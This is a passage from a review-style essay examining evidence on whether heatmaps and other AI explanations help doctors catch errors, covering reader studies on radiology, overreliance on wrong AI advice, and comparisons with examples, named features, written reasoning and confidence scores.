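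However, nobody saw the AI's answer and certainty without a heatmap, so these two alone might have produced the whole improvement. Still, the radiologists said they would reconsider a diagnosis if the AI was 70–80% certain and the heatmap looked plausible. A heatmap could conceivably be useless alone but help doctors decide which of the AI's answers to accept.

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent gain with Grad-CAM in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images for lung cancer, first without heatmaps and then with them. With heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors per 912 images to about one, and they read the images about 25% faster.

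The radiologists did better the second time and the heatmaps rarely misled them, but this result does not show that the heatmaps caused the improvement. The radiologists had already seen every image, and Nady and colleagues mention no break between the two readings long enough for the radiologists to forget the images. Familiarity alone could make people faster and help them notice something they had missed.

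Jungmann and colleagues' study shows how much radiologists' answers can change between readings even without AI. The radiologists classified the same 200 lesions twice, six weeks apart, and their agreement with their own earlier answers was only fair to moderate (Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The heatmaps in the lung study may also have revealed the AI's answer, since a bright patch on a nodule suggests that the AI classified it as cancerous. The classifier was right about 99.5% of its test images, so a radiologist who worked out its answers and copied them would have improved almost as much as the three in the study did. If those three did copy the AI, the heatmap helped only by communicating its prediction, and showing the word "cancer" might have worked just as well.

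The study was smaller than it looks because its 912 images came from only 24 patients, an average of 38 each, and neighbouring slices of one person's lungs look much alike. The improvement of 3.2 percentage points corresponds to about 29 images, so a changed opinion about a single patient could in principle account for all of it.

A better design would randomize whether the radiologists first read a scan with or without the heatmap, and leave several weeks between the readings. This would balance the effects of familiarity with the scan, though the study would still need a condition showing only the AI's prediction. Jin and colleagues had no break between readings either, but they included that condition.

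### Why the doctors gained so little

Locating the tumour is rarely the main difficulty in grading a glioma. A neurosurgeon who can already see the tumour needs to know which of its features suggest a high grade. Jin and colleagues concluded that their heatmaps failed because they included no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features, so the neurosurgeons could not use them to recognise wrong answers. The same problem may explain why heatmaps did not help people estimate age from faces.

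The neurosurgeons also could not reliably judge the AI by how a map looked. They rated how closely each map matched their own clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. One map for a correct answer averaged only 3.13, while one for a wrong answer averaged 6.65, although Jin and colleagues question whether that scan's reference diagnosis was right. A doctor who accepted the AI's answer only when the heatmap looked sensible would have made the wrong choice in both cases. The danger is greater if someone has tampered with the advice. In a mammography experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, about one in five manipulated cases led to a biased decision even though Grad-CAM heatmaps were available.

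Some of the radiologists' complaints were about which areas the maps highlighted. Ud Din and colleagues describe two studies of prostate MRI by Gulum and colleagues, each with ten participants. In the first, attribution maps did not help radiologists detect lesions. In the second, radiologists rated the maps low for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. Jungmann and colleagues' heatmaps mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists were looking for features such as asymmetry and distorted tissue. The radiologists found this unintuitive at first but became more comfortable with it over the session.

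Better maps might therefore help somewhat. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment by Famiglini and colleagues in which 16 clinicians were more accurate with activation maps based on a network's lower-level features than with maps based on higher-level ones. Lower layers usually have finer grids, so the maps may have shown more detail. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps got worse when they used lower layers, so more detailed maps may be worse in other ways.

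Many doctors also don't want to see a heatmap for every patient. Before showing each one, Jin and colleagues asked the neurosurgeons whether they wanted to see it. About two-thirds said yes in fewer than 30% of cases, and five of the 35 never did, while three always did. They were more likely to want an explanation when they disagreed with the AI. In a busy clinic, most of them probably wouldn't open the heatmap unless the AI's answer surprised them. So experiments that show a heatmap with every case don't reproduce how doctors would use it.

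### Heatmaps in working hospitals

All of these experiments took place outside normal care. Ud Din and colleagues classify four studies in their review as taking place in clinical settings with real patients, but they repeatedly describe one of these, from an emergency department, as the only real-world deployment. Another covered ultrasound scans of narrowed neck arteries at three centres and, according to Ud Din and colleagues, found a significant improvement in diagnosis. In a third, at six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans and found most of the explanations useful.

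The emergency department study, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), took place at two hospitals in Southern California during the first wave of the pandemic. The hospitals gave emergency physicians an AI that analysed chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Physicians often had to read these X-rays before a radiologist was available. The AI took an average of four minutes to produce a coloured map, which appeared next to the ordinary X-ray on any workstation in the department.

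These maps came from a segmentation network, which estimates the probability of disease at every pixel, although the review describes them as Grad-CAM heatmaps. A Grad-CAM heatmap marks the regions that influenced a separate answer, such as "pneumonia", whereas in this system the coloured map was the answer. The study therefore can't show whether an explanation adds anything to a prediction, and it provides little evidence about Grad-CAM.

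Ud Din and colleagues also write that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, but Carlile and colleagues did not measure this. They asked physicians three short questions about the system and received 202 responses, each about one X-ray. In 41 of these (20%), the physician said the map had contributed to a medical decision. The most common effects were on treatment (12 responses), further tests (11) and the length of the patient's stay in the department (11). Six physicians said the map had contributed to the final diagnosis.

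These answers are consistent with the map being useful. Most X-rays probably don't leave a physician in much doubt, so a tool that affects one decision in five could be valuable. Some physicians said that the map had drawn their attention to faint signs of pneumonia that they had missed. The study is evidence that emergency physicians will use a coloured map under pressure, but the researchers did not check whether the affected decisions were better or worse. Physicians could also decline to answer, so those who liked or disliked the tool may have been more likely to respond.

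Correcting these descriptions moves the neurosurgeons' study from the positive results to the null ones, if the standard is a gain over the AI's answer alone. The emergency department study, which the reviewers treat as an important null result, should not count as one. After these corrections, only two of the eight low-risk studies have a measured effect on diagnosis.

### Effects on patients

A more accurate diagnosis may not benefit the patient if it comes too late to change the treatment or identifies a disease that would never have caused harm. Ud Din and colleagues found that studies of explanations rarely measure patient outcomes. No study in their review followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the AI, stopped looking at the explanations, or lost some of their own skill.

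Carlile and colleagues came closest to reporting a benefit for patients. Several physicians told the researchers that the AI had prompted them to order COVID-19 tests, and that some patients tested positive and went into quarantine. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of those patients would have been tested anyway, or how many others had unnecessary tests.

A trial could randomly assign patients to doctors who see the AI's answer with or without a heatmap, then compare missed diseases, unnecessary biopsies and delays in treatment. If heatmaps raised diagnostic accuracy from 88% to 89%, the trial would need roughly 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference in rarer outcomes, such as deaths from a missed cancer, would take even more patients. Reader studies need fewer cases because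 the same doctors can read the same scans with and without heatmaps, but they can't measure how the diagnoses affect patients.

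## Why do people accept a wrong answer that comes with an explanation?

After seeing heatmaps, the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study corrected only three of the 47 mistakes they had shared with the AI. Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations rarely expose errors. A heatmap that highlights a sensible part of the image may look like proof that the answer is right, or the heatmaps for right and wrong answers may be too similar to tell apart. People may also take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and not examine it closely, or they may decide that checking isn't worth the effort.

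### Heatmaps that marked the wrong thing

Sensible-looking heatmaps are only part of the problem if people also accept wrong answers whose heatmaps mark something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in JAMA in 2023. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

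Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps marked signs of age such as low bone density, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes.

Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The heatmaps therefore added 1.5 points, about as little as explanations added in Haag's pooled results. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians who saw heatmaps that exposed the fault were still about nine points less accurate than clinicians without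 AI.

Clinicians may not have noticed which area the heatmap highlighted, or may not have understood what it meant. A clinician cannot tell from a bright patch on a collarbone that the model is estimating the patient's age. Clinicians also have good reason to treat an odd heatmap as weak evidence of a wrong answer, because heatmaps can miss the target when the answer is right. In the 2022 chest X-ray benchmark, Grad-CAM's maps often missed pacemakers and tubes, even though the network detected them very accurately.

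### Sensible explanations of wrong answers

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured how much the content of an explanation matters. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, most of whom were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct, but not how faithfully it reflected the way the AI reached its suggestion.

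Sensible explanations made wrong suggestions more convincing. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs. The radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants who saw them tended to agree with the AI. People were 10.1% more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it came with a relatively correct written explanation than when it came with none.

Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when a good map accompanied a wrong suggestion or a poor map accompanied a right one. When the heatmap's quality matched the suggestion's correctness, people who saw both a heatmap and text were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw no explanation. Over all the images, the gains and losses cancelled out, and the four conditions did not differ significantly.

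Heatmaps seem to contain some evidence about whether an answer is right, but it is misleading often enough to cancel out the benefit. The laypeople in Kim and colleagues' bird study could barely tell heatmaps for right answers from those for wrong ones. But Kayser and colleagues' radiologists found much less correct information in the explanations of wrong suggestions. The radiologists had also judged the suggestions themselves, which may have influenced their ratings. Still, the participants in that study, who did not know which suggestions were wrong, were better at rejecting the wrong ones when the explanation was poor.

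For some errors, a heatmap may contain no useful evidence. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists read the same 15 mammograms. They made 2,760 decisions, rating each breast on the BI-RADS scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean greater suspicion of cancer. A simulated AI gave the wrong rating for 8 of the 30 breasts, by one point in six cases and by two points in the others.

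The radiologists were right in 78% of decisions when the AI was right and in 28% when it was wrong. One group saw only the AI's ratings, a second could also open heatmaps, and a third could open heatmaps and a bar chart of factors such as the lesion's shape and the patient's age. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors.

A senior radiologist drew these heatmaps by hand to mark the area most likely to be abnormal. A lesion's location does little to settle whether it should be rated 3 or 4, so the radiologists could seldom have used the heatmap to correct the AI's rating. The heatmaps gave no clear protection, but the experiment doesn't show that radiologists overlooked a useful clue. It could also have missed a modest benefit, because it divided the 92 people into seven groups. The experiment used the other four groups to test whether videos about the strengths and weaknesses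 of AI would change radiologists' decisions, and found no significant effect.

The difference between 78% and 28% probably overstates the AI's influence. Everyone saw the same wrong ratings for the same breasts, and those breasts may have been harder to rate. But the radiologists' average errors mostly matched the AI's in direction and size, which difficulty alone would not explain.

### Do people inspect the explanation?

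If people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, its content should matter little. The written explanations in Kayser and colleagues' study come closest to this pattern. Participants preferred them to every other condition and believed the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only heatmaps, and 7.3 points less than people who saw both. The clinical quality of the text also affected participants' accuracy less than the quality of the heatmaps did, so people apparently trusted fluent medical prose even when its content was poor.

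Participants trusted the heatmaps much less and ranked them last on average, slightly below no explanation. Adding heatmaps to the text reduced overreliance, which is one of the better results for Grad-CAM in medicine, although the text had caused that overreliance.

The format of a written explanation may matter too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues on advice from large language models. The report states that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists rely on the advice more appropriately, while lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

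In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists were more willing to adopt a simulated AI for assessing how far lung cancer had spread if it came with any of three types of explanation. They also felt that the explanations helped them confirm or challenge its advice. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues found that attribution methods often improved clinicians' opinions of an AI, but it was unclear whether these methods affected how often clinicians accepted its advice uncritically.

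People look at heatmaps, but only briefly. The radiologists reading mammograms opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, and kept them open for 13% of the examination time on average. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. In Kayser and colleagues' study, people took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap and 43.1 with a heatmap and text.

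For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked in a simulated hospital room. A mannequin stood in for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses and could change their own. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe. The screen also showed four non-heatmap explanations, including similar cases from the training data and the patient features that most influenced the AI.

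The eye tracker recorded an average of 962 fixations, or moments when the gaze rests on one spot, on the AI screen in unsafe scenarios and 704 in safe ones (p = 0.002). Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not significant. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe advice, but there is no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what was wrong with it. With so few participants, the study may have missed a real increase. The physicians' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how often they looked at it.

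*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports the same pattern from a very similar simulation, so the two results may not be independent. Physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but let some unsafe ones through. They paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. A human colleague could also persuade a minority of them to follow an unsafe recommendation.

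Explanations that are quick to read may encourage people to skip checking the advice. In a 2024 experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong in two cases. Some saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

| Explanation | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
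|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the AI more readily and more quickly, whether or not it was right. The researchers call this reliance without verification "simple trust". It helped significantly when the advice was right and hurt slightly, but not significantly, when the advice was wrong. Averaged over the eight cases, physicians with boxes were right about 75% of the time, which is no better than accepting every suggestion. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes increase trust compared with the AI's answer alone.

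### The effort of checking

Accepting an answer without checking it may be a choice rather than a lapse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, though not always consciously. In a simplified version of this idea, checking is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\,q\,V > c$$

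where $p$ is the AI's accuracy, $q$ is the chance that checking will reveal an error if there is one, $V$ is the value of avoiding a mistake, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and each mistake costs a person 50 cents. If checking reveals every error, it is worth 10 cents of effort per case. If it reveals only one error in ten, it is worth one cent, and most people will sensibly not bother.

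Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explanations did not change overreliance. In harder ones, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's predictions, because checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. Overreliance fell further when the explanations were easier to understand, and it also fell when the researchers offered more money for right answers. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for difficult mazes.

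Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that, in earlier experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. If an AI lists the ingredients of a meal, for example, adding up their calories is hardly easier than estimating the total from the photograph. This could explain many of the disappointing results elsewhere.

The effect of money suggests that doctors might check more carefully when a real patient is at risk than in an online experiment, if they have the time. But higher stakes (a large $V$) can't help much if the explanation is unlikely to reveal the error ($q$ close to zero), as was probably the case for the heatmaps on the mammograms.

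### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path could take a long time, but anyone can trace the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, they can solve the maze themselves. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

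Even a very poor AI would be useful under these conditions. In their example, an AI has to choose among 1,000 labels for an image and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every right answer. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would then reach

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

The pair would therefore achieve complementarity.

Most explanations don't let people check whether the answer is right. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film. An explanation can therefore be plausible even when the answer is wrong. An answer can also be right when its explanation looks wrong. If a lung cancer classifier's heatmap marks something outside the lungs, a doctor should be suspicious,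 but the diagnosis may still be correct. The doctor then has to make the diagnosis without help, or may wrongly reject the classifier's answer.

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from experiments on explained AI advice. They judged that in 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Of these, 21 showed no complementarity, which means people and the AI together doing better than either alone. Both studies that used heatmaps were among the 21. The other three results showed complementarity, but people did just as well with only predictions and confidence scores. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementarity.

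This perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld classified published experiments whose outcomes they could already see, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of opinion. The five successes came from one maze task and four sets of questions answered in words, so they provide no direct evidence about medical images. Complementarity is also a demanding standard. Nguyen and colleagues found some benefit from heatmaps on photographs of everyday objects, but Fok and Weld count their study as one of the two heatmap failures.

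The argument still makes sense of much of the evidence. A heatmap could help a doctor verify a fracture that is hard to find but obvious once seen, because it marks where to look. It can't help the doctor verify the grade of a brain tumour that is already in plain view. It also can't help verify that a bone is intact, just as a faulty path doesn't prove that a maze has no exit.

Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A heatmap that led a doctor to a real fracture would be useful even if the model had relied on something else. Developers still need faithful explanations to find faults in a model, and doctors may need them to learn over time when to trust it.

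### When accepting a wrong answer is reasonable

Accepting a wrong answer can be a reasonable decision. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore propose judging people by whether they relied on the more accurate option, the AI or themselves, given what they could know at the time. They call this strategy-graded reliance.

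By that standard, the radiologists reading mammograms may have relied on the AI too little. The AI's ratings were right 73% of the time. The radiologists were right 61% of the time when they did not open the ratings and 64% of the time overall, so they would have done better by accepting every rating. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. They had no reliable way of knowing which ratings to reject, and being more sceptical of the ratings overall would have made their results worse.

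### Recent attempts to make people check

Newer research has not settled how to help people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people did both. The interventions in these experiments, which included explanations, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Nearly all the studies tested novices.

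Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, applied the idea of verification to chest X-rays. They asked 56 medical students and doctors to decide whether each of 24 X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card with no heatmap that told them which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung.

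When the AI was wrong, people who had the card available looked back and forth between the AI's answer and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, versus 6.04 times for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.12 seconds versus 4.26. Both differences were larger than when the AI was right. The extra looking may reflect uncertainty rather than successful checking, but it shows that an explanation can lead people to look at the evidence again.

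The effect on their decisions was small. People with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong answers, and people without it rejected 51.2%. The difference was about nine decisions in total, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. Even with instructions on where to look and what to look for, participants accepted more than four in ten of the AI's wrong answers.

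## Do examples, concepts, words or confidence scores help more than heatmaps?

A heatmap shows people where to look, and other kinds of explanation let them check different things. Suppose an AI labels a mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

| What the AI adds to its answer | Example | What a dermatologist can check |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A red patch on the lower left edge | Whether anything there looks suspicious |
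| Similar cases | Three melanomas from the training images | Whether the mole really resembles them |
| Altered image | A version of the mole that the AI would call harmless | Whether the difference is medically relevant |
| Named features | "Irregular border, several colours" | Whether the mole has these features and whether they suggest melanoma |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph arguing for melanoma | Whether each step is true and the conclusion follows |
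| Confidence score | "72% certain" | Nothing about the mole, but a low score is a reason to look again |

Reviewers disagree about whether these differences affect decisions. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based and concept-based explanations tend to improve both clinicians' opinions of an AI and their decisions, while attribution methods improve opinions more clearly than decisions. But Haag's 2026 meta-analysis found no significant difference in accuracy between types of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues' conclusion also rests on few studies, since only 11 of the 51 they reviewed used examples and six used concepts.

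### Altered images and similar cases

Altered images have produced some of the largest effects of any type of explanation. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested them in *GANterfactual* with a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look cloudy, but a heatmap marks roughly the same places whether the classifier detected cloudy or clear areas, so it does not show which mattered.

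The researchers made the altered images by training two networks together. One turns X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays showing pneumonia, and the other does the reverse. Training penalises the networks if an image comes back different after passing through both, which discourages unnecessary changes. It also penalises them if an altered image does not change the classifier's prediction. With this second penalty, 94.7% of the altered images changed the prediction, compared with 37.8% without it.

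In the study, 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare, tried to predict the classifier's answers for 12 X-rays. One group could move a slider that gradually turned each X-ray into its altered version. For the other two groups, the slider added a heatmap from either LIME or LRP. The group with altered images predicted the answers far better than either heatmap group, by about 1.5 standard deviations.

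However, the altered image revealed the classifier's answer because it was always designed to produce the opposite answer. If the lungs cleared as the slider moved, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia". There is better evidence of understanding in how people described the classifier's reasoning afterwards. Those who saw altered images were more accurate, by 0.85 standard deviations compared with LRP and 0.66 compared with LIME. They also trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but this was hardly an advantage, because it was wrong about half of the X-rays.

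Ud Din and colleagues call this the most rigorous study in their review. But it measured how well laypeople understood a classifier, not how well clinicians diagnosed patients, and it had no group without explanations.

Showing people similar cases has had mixed results. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, similar cases helped people more than Grad-CAM did with everyday objects. But with dog breeds, people were less accurate when they saw similar cases than when they saw only a confidence score.

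Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, showed doctors similar cases instead of the AI's answer, hoping that the doctors would keep thinking for themselves. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. After a doctor made a first diagnosis, the system retrieved three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's and one that did not. The doctor then gave a final answer.

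The rise in accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% was not statistically significant (p = 0.53), although Ud Din and colleagues describe it as significant. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 and making five wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The doctors kept 50 of their 61 original mistakes, perhaps partly because two of the three examples always supported their first answer.

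Ud Din and colleagues also list this study as one of only two in which explanations had a positive effect on safety. The other used contrasting "judicial" explanations, which argue for different diagnoses. Cabitza and colleagues never showed the doctors an AI's answer, so their study is not evidence that similar cases help people reject a wrong one. Avoiding heatmaps does not guarantee safety either. In another study in the review, which used SHAP scores and explanations based on decision trees, clinicians went along with the AI in 86% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made it wrong.

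### Words and probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps with written explanations and probabilities. In two experiments, science and engineering students solved visual puzzles and earned money for each right answer. Each puzzle showed a grid of patterns with one panel missing and eight options for filling it.

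In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing either a heatmap or an explanation by a large language model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% with the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. The explanation made them more confident (p = 0.010) but not more accurate.

The second experiment put 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a heatmap, a written explanation, or the probability that the AI gave to each option. The AI answered six of the ten puzzles correctly. These four groups were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. Each was significantly more accurate than the group working alone, but the four did not differ significantly from one another (p = 1.000 after correction for multiple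 comparisons).

When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations chose the right option in 16.2% of cases (about 13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for students with probabilities. This difference looks large, but the researchers reported only a test of whether the four groups differed overall, and the result just missed significance (p = 0.055).

Students with written explanations also followed the AI more often when it was right, 84.2% of the time compared with 75.8%, which was not significant in the overall test either (p = 0.210). The two differences partly cancel out. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the written explanations give

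$$0.6 \times 0.842 + 0.4 \times 0.162 = 0.57$$

and the probabilities give 0.605. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the heatmaps and probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving network. The students therefore saw different wrong answers, and some may have been easier to spot.

Written explanations did much better in the third experiment, in which 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. GPT-5 supplied the AI's answers, and six of the ten were again correct.

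| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Plus probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Plus an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Plus the language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations made students significantly more accurate than any of the other three conditions did (p < 0.001). They helped students both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, which few explanations in any study have done. The evidence that they helped students correct wrong answers is weaker, because the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting errors, and one may be a copying mistake.

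Fok and Weld's idea of verifiability may explain why words helped with the logic questions but not with the visual puzzles. An explanation of a logic question uses the same words as the question, so a student can compare each step with the text. With a visual puzzle, the student has to translate the explanation back into shapes. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to give it the numbers. But the tasks, models and explanations all changed between the experiments, so Cohen and colleagues cannot say which change made the difference.

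X-rays are more like the puzzles, because a sentence about a shadow on the lung only helps a reader who can find and judge the shadow. Written explanations were also the most misleading kind in Kayser and colleagues' study of chest X-rays.

Probabilities require less reading, but they are useful only if they are lower when the AI is wrong. On the logic questions, GPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than students who saw only its answers.

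The students didn't make full use of the AI's probabilities on the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers they had already collected. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the probability of its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, nine percentage points more often than the students who saw the same probabilities. The rule still needs to be tested with new participants.

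Seeing the AI's certainty may also have helped the radiologists in Jungmann and colleagues' mammography study. When they changed a diagnosis after seeing only a heatmap, 55% of the changes were wrong, compared with 37% when they also saw the AI's answer and its certainty. The radiologists never saw the answer without the certainty, so the answer alone may explain the improvement.

### Named features

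Concept-based explanations come closest to the way doctors explain a diagnosis to each other. Some come from a concept bottleneck model, a network that first estimates whether an image shows certain named features and then uses only those estimates to choose an answer. A user can check each estimate against the image and check whether the features fit the answer. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (2025) gives a skin cancer example in which the AI's judgement about a lesion's symmetry did not fit its diagnosis, which would be a good reason to look again.

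These models also let users correct a feature and see whether the answer changes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this with 12 doctors with expertise in skin disease. Each doctor diagnosed ten photographs with help from an AI that diagnosed seven of them correctly. All the doctors saw the AI's estimates for features such as "plaque" and "scale" and could change them with sliders. Half also saw heatmaps.

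Doctors with heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time and doctors without them 75.0%. The difference, four diagnoses out of 60 in each group, was not significant (p = 0.09). The researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether heatmaps help. A two-tailed test, which also checks for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.18. The result weakly suggests that heatmaps may be worth adding to named features. It can't show whether the features themselves helped, because every doctor saw them.

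Seven doctors made 93 changes with the sliders, but only 14 of these changed the AI's diagnosis. The doctors' corrections often made the list of features more accurate without improving the diagnosis. The AI apparently weighted the features differently than the doctors expected. A doctor can therefore confirm that a lesion has a scaly surface and still misjudge how much this affected the AI's diagnosis.

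Furby and colleagues also had 104 laypeople play blackjack with an AI that suggested moves. The AI's named features included the total value of the player's cards.

| What players saw | Accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Plus named features | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Players chose the right move more often with named features (p = 0.042), but this was another one-tailed test, and a two-tailed one would give about 0.08. With the accurate AI, players who also had sliders and heatmaps were right only about 83% of the time, so the additions seem to have cancelled out the benefit. The features are also unusually useful in blackjack, because a player's card total is most of what they need to choose a move, whereas a doctor needs to know much more than that a lesion is scaly to make a diagnosis.

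Radiologists in a study by Gulum and colleagues rated attribution maps of prostate scans poorly. In another prostate MRI study, reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, readers considered concept-based explanations more clinically relevant than gradient-based ones. Both studies involved the same specialty and organ, so this comparison is fairer than most. But the comparison is only of preferences, and Buçinca and colleagues found that the explanation people prefer may not be the one that best helps them notice errors.

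### Heatmaps with labels

Combining heatmaps with named features seems an obvious way to show both which feature influenced a network's decision and where it is in the image. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that are already trained. For a photograph of a bird, the method can produce a map labelled "yellow beak".

1. Collect phrases that describe each class, such as "yellow beak" or "floppy ears".
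2. Have a separate program outline each feature in many photographs. Drop features that it rarely finds, and check that the rest cover enough of the object.
3. Record how the classifier responds to outlined areas that contain the feature and to areas that contain other features. Subtract the second average response from the first.
4. Average the result over all positions, which leaves one weight for each of the classifier's feature maps. Use the weights to find the feature in a new photograph.
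5. Multiply this map by an LRP heatmap adjusted for the feature, so that only places that contain the feature and also influenced the answer remain.
6. Blank out the feature in the photograph and measure how far the probability of the class falls. Use this fall to weight the feature's map, then add up the maps for all features.

The fourth step combines the feature maps as Grad-CAM does, but takes the weights from examples of a feature instead of the gradients of a class score. The map therefore shows where in the image the classifier responds the way it does to yellow beaks, but it doesn't show what raised the score for "goldfinch".

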